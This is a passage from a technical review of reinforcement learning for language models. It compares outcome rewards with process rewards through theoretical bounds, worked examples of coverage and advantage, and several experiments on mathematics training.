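An experiment tested the prediction on a language model with 3 billion parameters. The model had to find the value of a variable from a jumbled list of equations, and problems that needed more reasoning counted as more difficult. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. After training on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. A mix from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though the model had never trained on a problem as hard as those in the test. Training only on very easy problems didn't work. The effect is large but weaker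 than the near-total stall in the theorem, because the model trained only on hard problems still learned to solve about half of them.

### Outcome and process rewards in theory

A *process reward* scores the intermediate steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. It seems like it should be much more informative than an outcome reward. If one bad step in a 20-step solution leads to a wrong answer, an outcome reward penalizes all 20 steps and doesn't show which one was bad.

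Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions, when a learner has a fixed set of recorded runs, there is little difference between learning from the reward for every step and learning from only the total for each run. With only the totals, the learner can look for the step-by-step reward function whose sums fit them best, and then use its values in place of recorded step rewards.

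This can work because different runs pass through the same states. Suppose that two routes, 1 and 2, lead to a state X, and two others, 3 and 4, lead on from it. The totals are:

| | Then route 3 | Then route 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 first | 5 | 6 |
| Route 2 first | 7 | 8 |

Route 2 is therefore worth 2 more than route 1, and route 4 is worth 1 more than route 3. The totals don't determine how the 5 is split between routes 1 and 3. But moving a constant between the two parts is potential shaping at X, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

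Jia and colleagues show that the error in a policy's estimated value is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) √(C log(M/δ) / N)

where M is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain it. Learning from step-by-step rewards depends on C too, so outcome rewards cost only an extra factor that grows as a power of H.

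C compares individual steps. Comparing whole runs, which seemed necessary before this result, can give far larger numbers. Suppose the data come from an agent that tosses a coin at each of 20 steps to choose left or right, while the new policy always goes right. If the choices don't affect which state comes next, the new policy goes right twice as often as the agent at each step, so C is 2. But the new policy is 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times as likely as the agent to go right at all 20 steps.

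In text generation, however, the two ratios are the same, as Jia and colleagues point out for models that generate one token at a time. The last state contains all the earlier tokens, so the last state and action together are the whole run, and C is again 1,048,576. The theorem still applies, but its guarantee can be very poor for both kinds of reward.

The model's starting ability can keep C small. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a new policy writes only those correct answers, in the same proportions as before. The new policy makes each correct answer 1/p times as likely, so C is 1/p. If p is 0.001, for example, C is 1,000. In this setting, coverage is good when the model already answers correctly reasonably often. A second version of the theorem requires coverage of only the best policy.

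In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that collects its own data. They again find that outcome rewards are almost as good as step-by-step rewards if a single data distribution could cover all the policies being considered and the learner's functions can represent the true rewards and values. When each action has only one possible outcome, as in plain text generation, a simpler algorithm is enough.

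But they also construct a family of tasks in which the gap is exponential. Each task has just two steps, the learner knows the dynamics, and the reward for each step is a simple function of d numbers. The number of episodes the learner needs grows roughly as d² with a reward for each step, but exponentially in d with only the total. Chen and colleagues show that learning from the totals is as hard as a known problem in which the reward is the same for almost every choice and rises only near one hidden direction.

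The two results are consistent because they rely on different assumptions. The favourable one assumes coverage, meaning that the learner has data similar to what a good policy would produce, and this lets it learn from total rewards. In the unfavourable one, there are too many possible choices for the data to cover. A learner with step-by-step rewards can still succeed there because each reward has a simple form, but adding the rewards together hides that form. Language models have a huge number of possible answers, as in the unfavourable case, but their earlier training often supplies the coverage that the favourable result needs.

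Jia and colleagues also prove which process rewards are safe to use. One is the *advantage* of a step under any fixed policy: its Q-value minus the value of the state before it. The Q-value alone isn't safe. Suppose a model can begin a proof with method A or method B. At its present level it would go on to succeed 60% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. With the best possible second step, A leads to success 70% of the time and B always does. The Q-values add up to 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 for A and 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 for B, so a model that maximises them chooses A. If v is the value of the starting state, the advantages add up to

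(0.6 - v) + (0.7 - 0.6) = 0.7 - v for A

(0.2 - v) + (1 - 0.2) = 1 - v for B

and the model correctly chooses B. The intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential shaping. Wu and colleagues give the general condition. Every policy that is best under a process reward is also best for the final outcome exactly when, at each point, the actions that are best under the process reward are all among those that are best for the outcome.

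### Direct comparisons of the two rewards

Recent experiments disagree about which kind of reward works better, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers obtained the process reward. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. After equal amounts of training, the models scored as follows on 1,319 test questions:

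| Weight of process reward | Weight of outcome reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The process reward did clearly better than the outcome reward, but it relied on worked solutions that the outcome reward didn't have. It also made the model's reasoning longer and less coherent. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the solutions from the model trained with the process reward were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained on outcomes.

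Singh and colleagues tested a process reward that needs no reference solutions. They cut each solution at five points, let the model finish it four times from each point, and rewarded each segment for the change in the success rate, which estimates the segment's advantage. After the same number of updates, the model trained with this reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with the outcome reward alone. But the extra attempts used 91% of the tokens the model generated. With an equal token budget, the model trained with the process reward received only 50 updates, against 584 for the other model, and was 14.3 points less accurate. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points less accurate. Finishing the solution once from each point instead of four times reduced these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points.

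The comparison covered 1,668 training runs on six models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the solutions were fairly short. This is much stronger evidence than a single run of each kind, but it doesn't rule out process rewards that take fewer resources to produce or that contain new information. Singh and colleagues derived their process reward from the same check of the final answer as the outcome reward, so it could only redistribute credit. The reference solutions of Palandye and colleagues and the puzzle rules of Zhu and colleagues gave the model information that the final check did not.

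An outcome reward can even train a model to judge individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,200 solutions written by other models. The model had to reason about each solution, mark every step as right or wrong, and then say whether the whole solution was correct. The reward depended only on the final judgment, but the model's score on a test of finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Checking the steps carefully makes the final judgment more likely to be right, so rewarding a correct judgment also encourages careful checking.

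Fan and colleagues expect this to work less well when the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, or when the outcome depends only loosely on whether the steps are correct. Mathematics suits this training because one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. On tasks where agents use tools over many turns, the same training raised the share of first errors the model found only from 43.7% to 49.1%.
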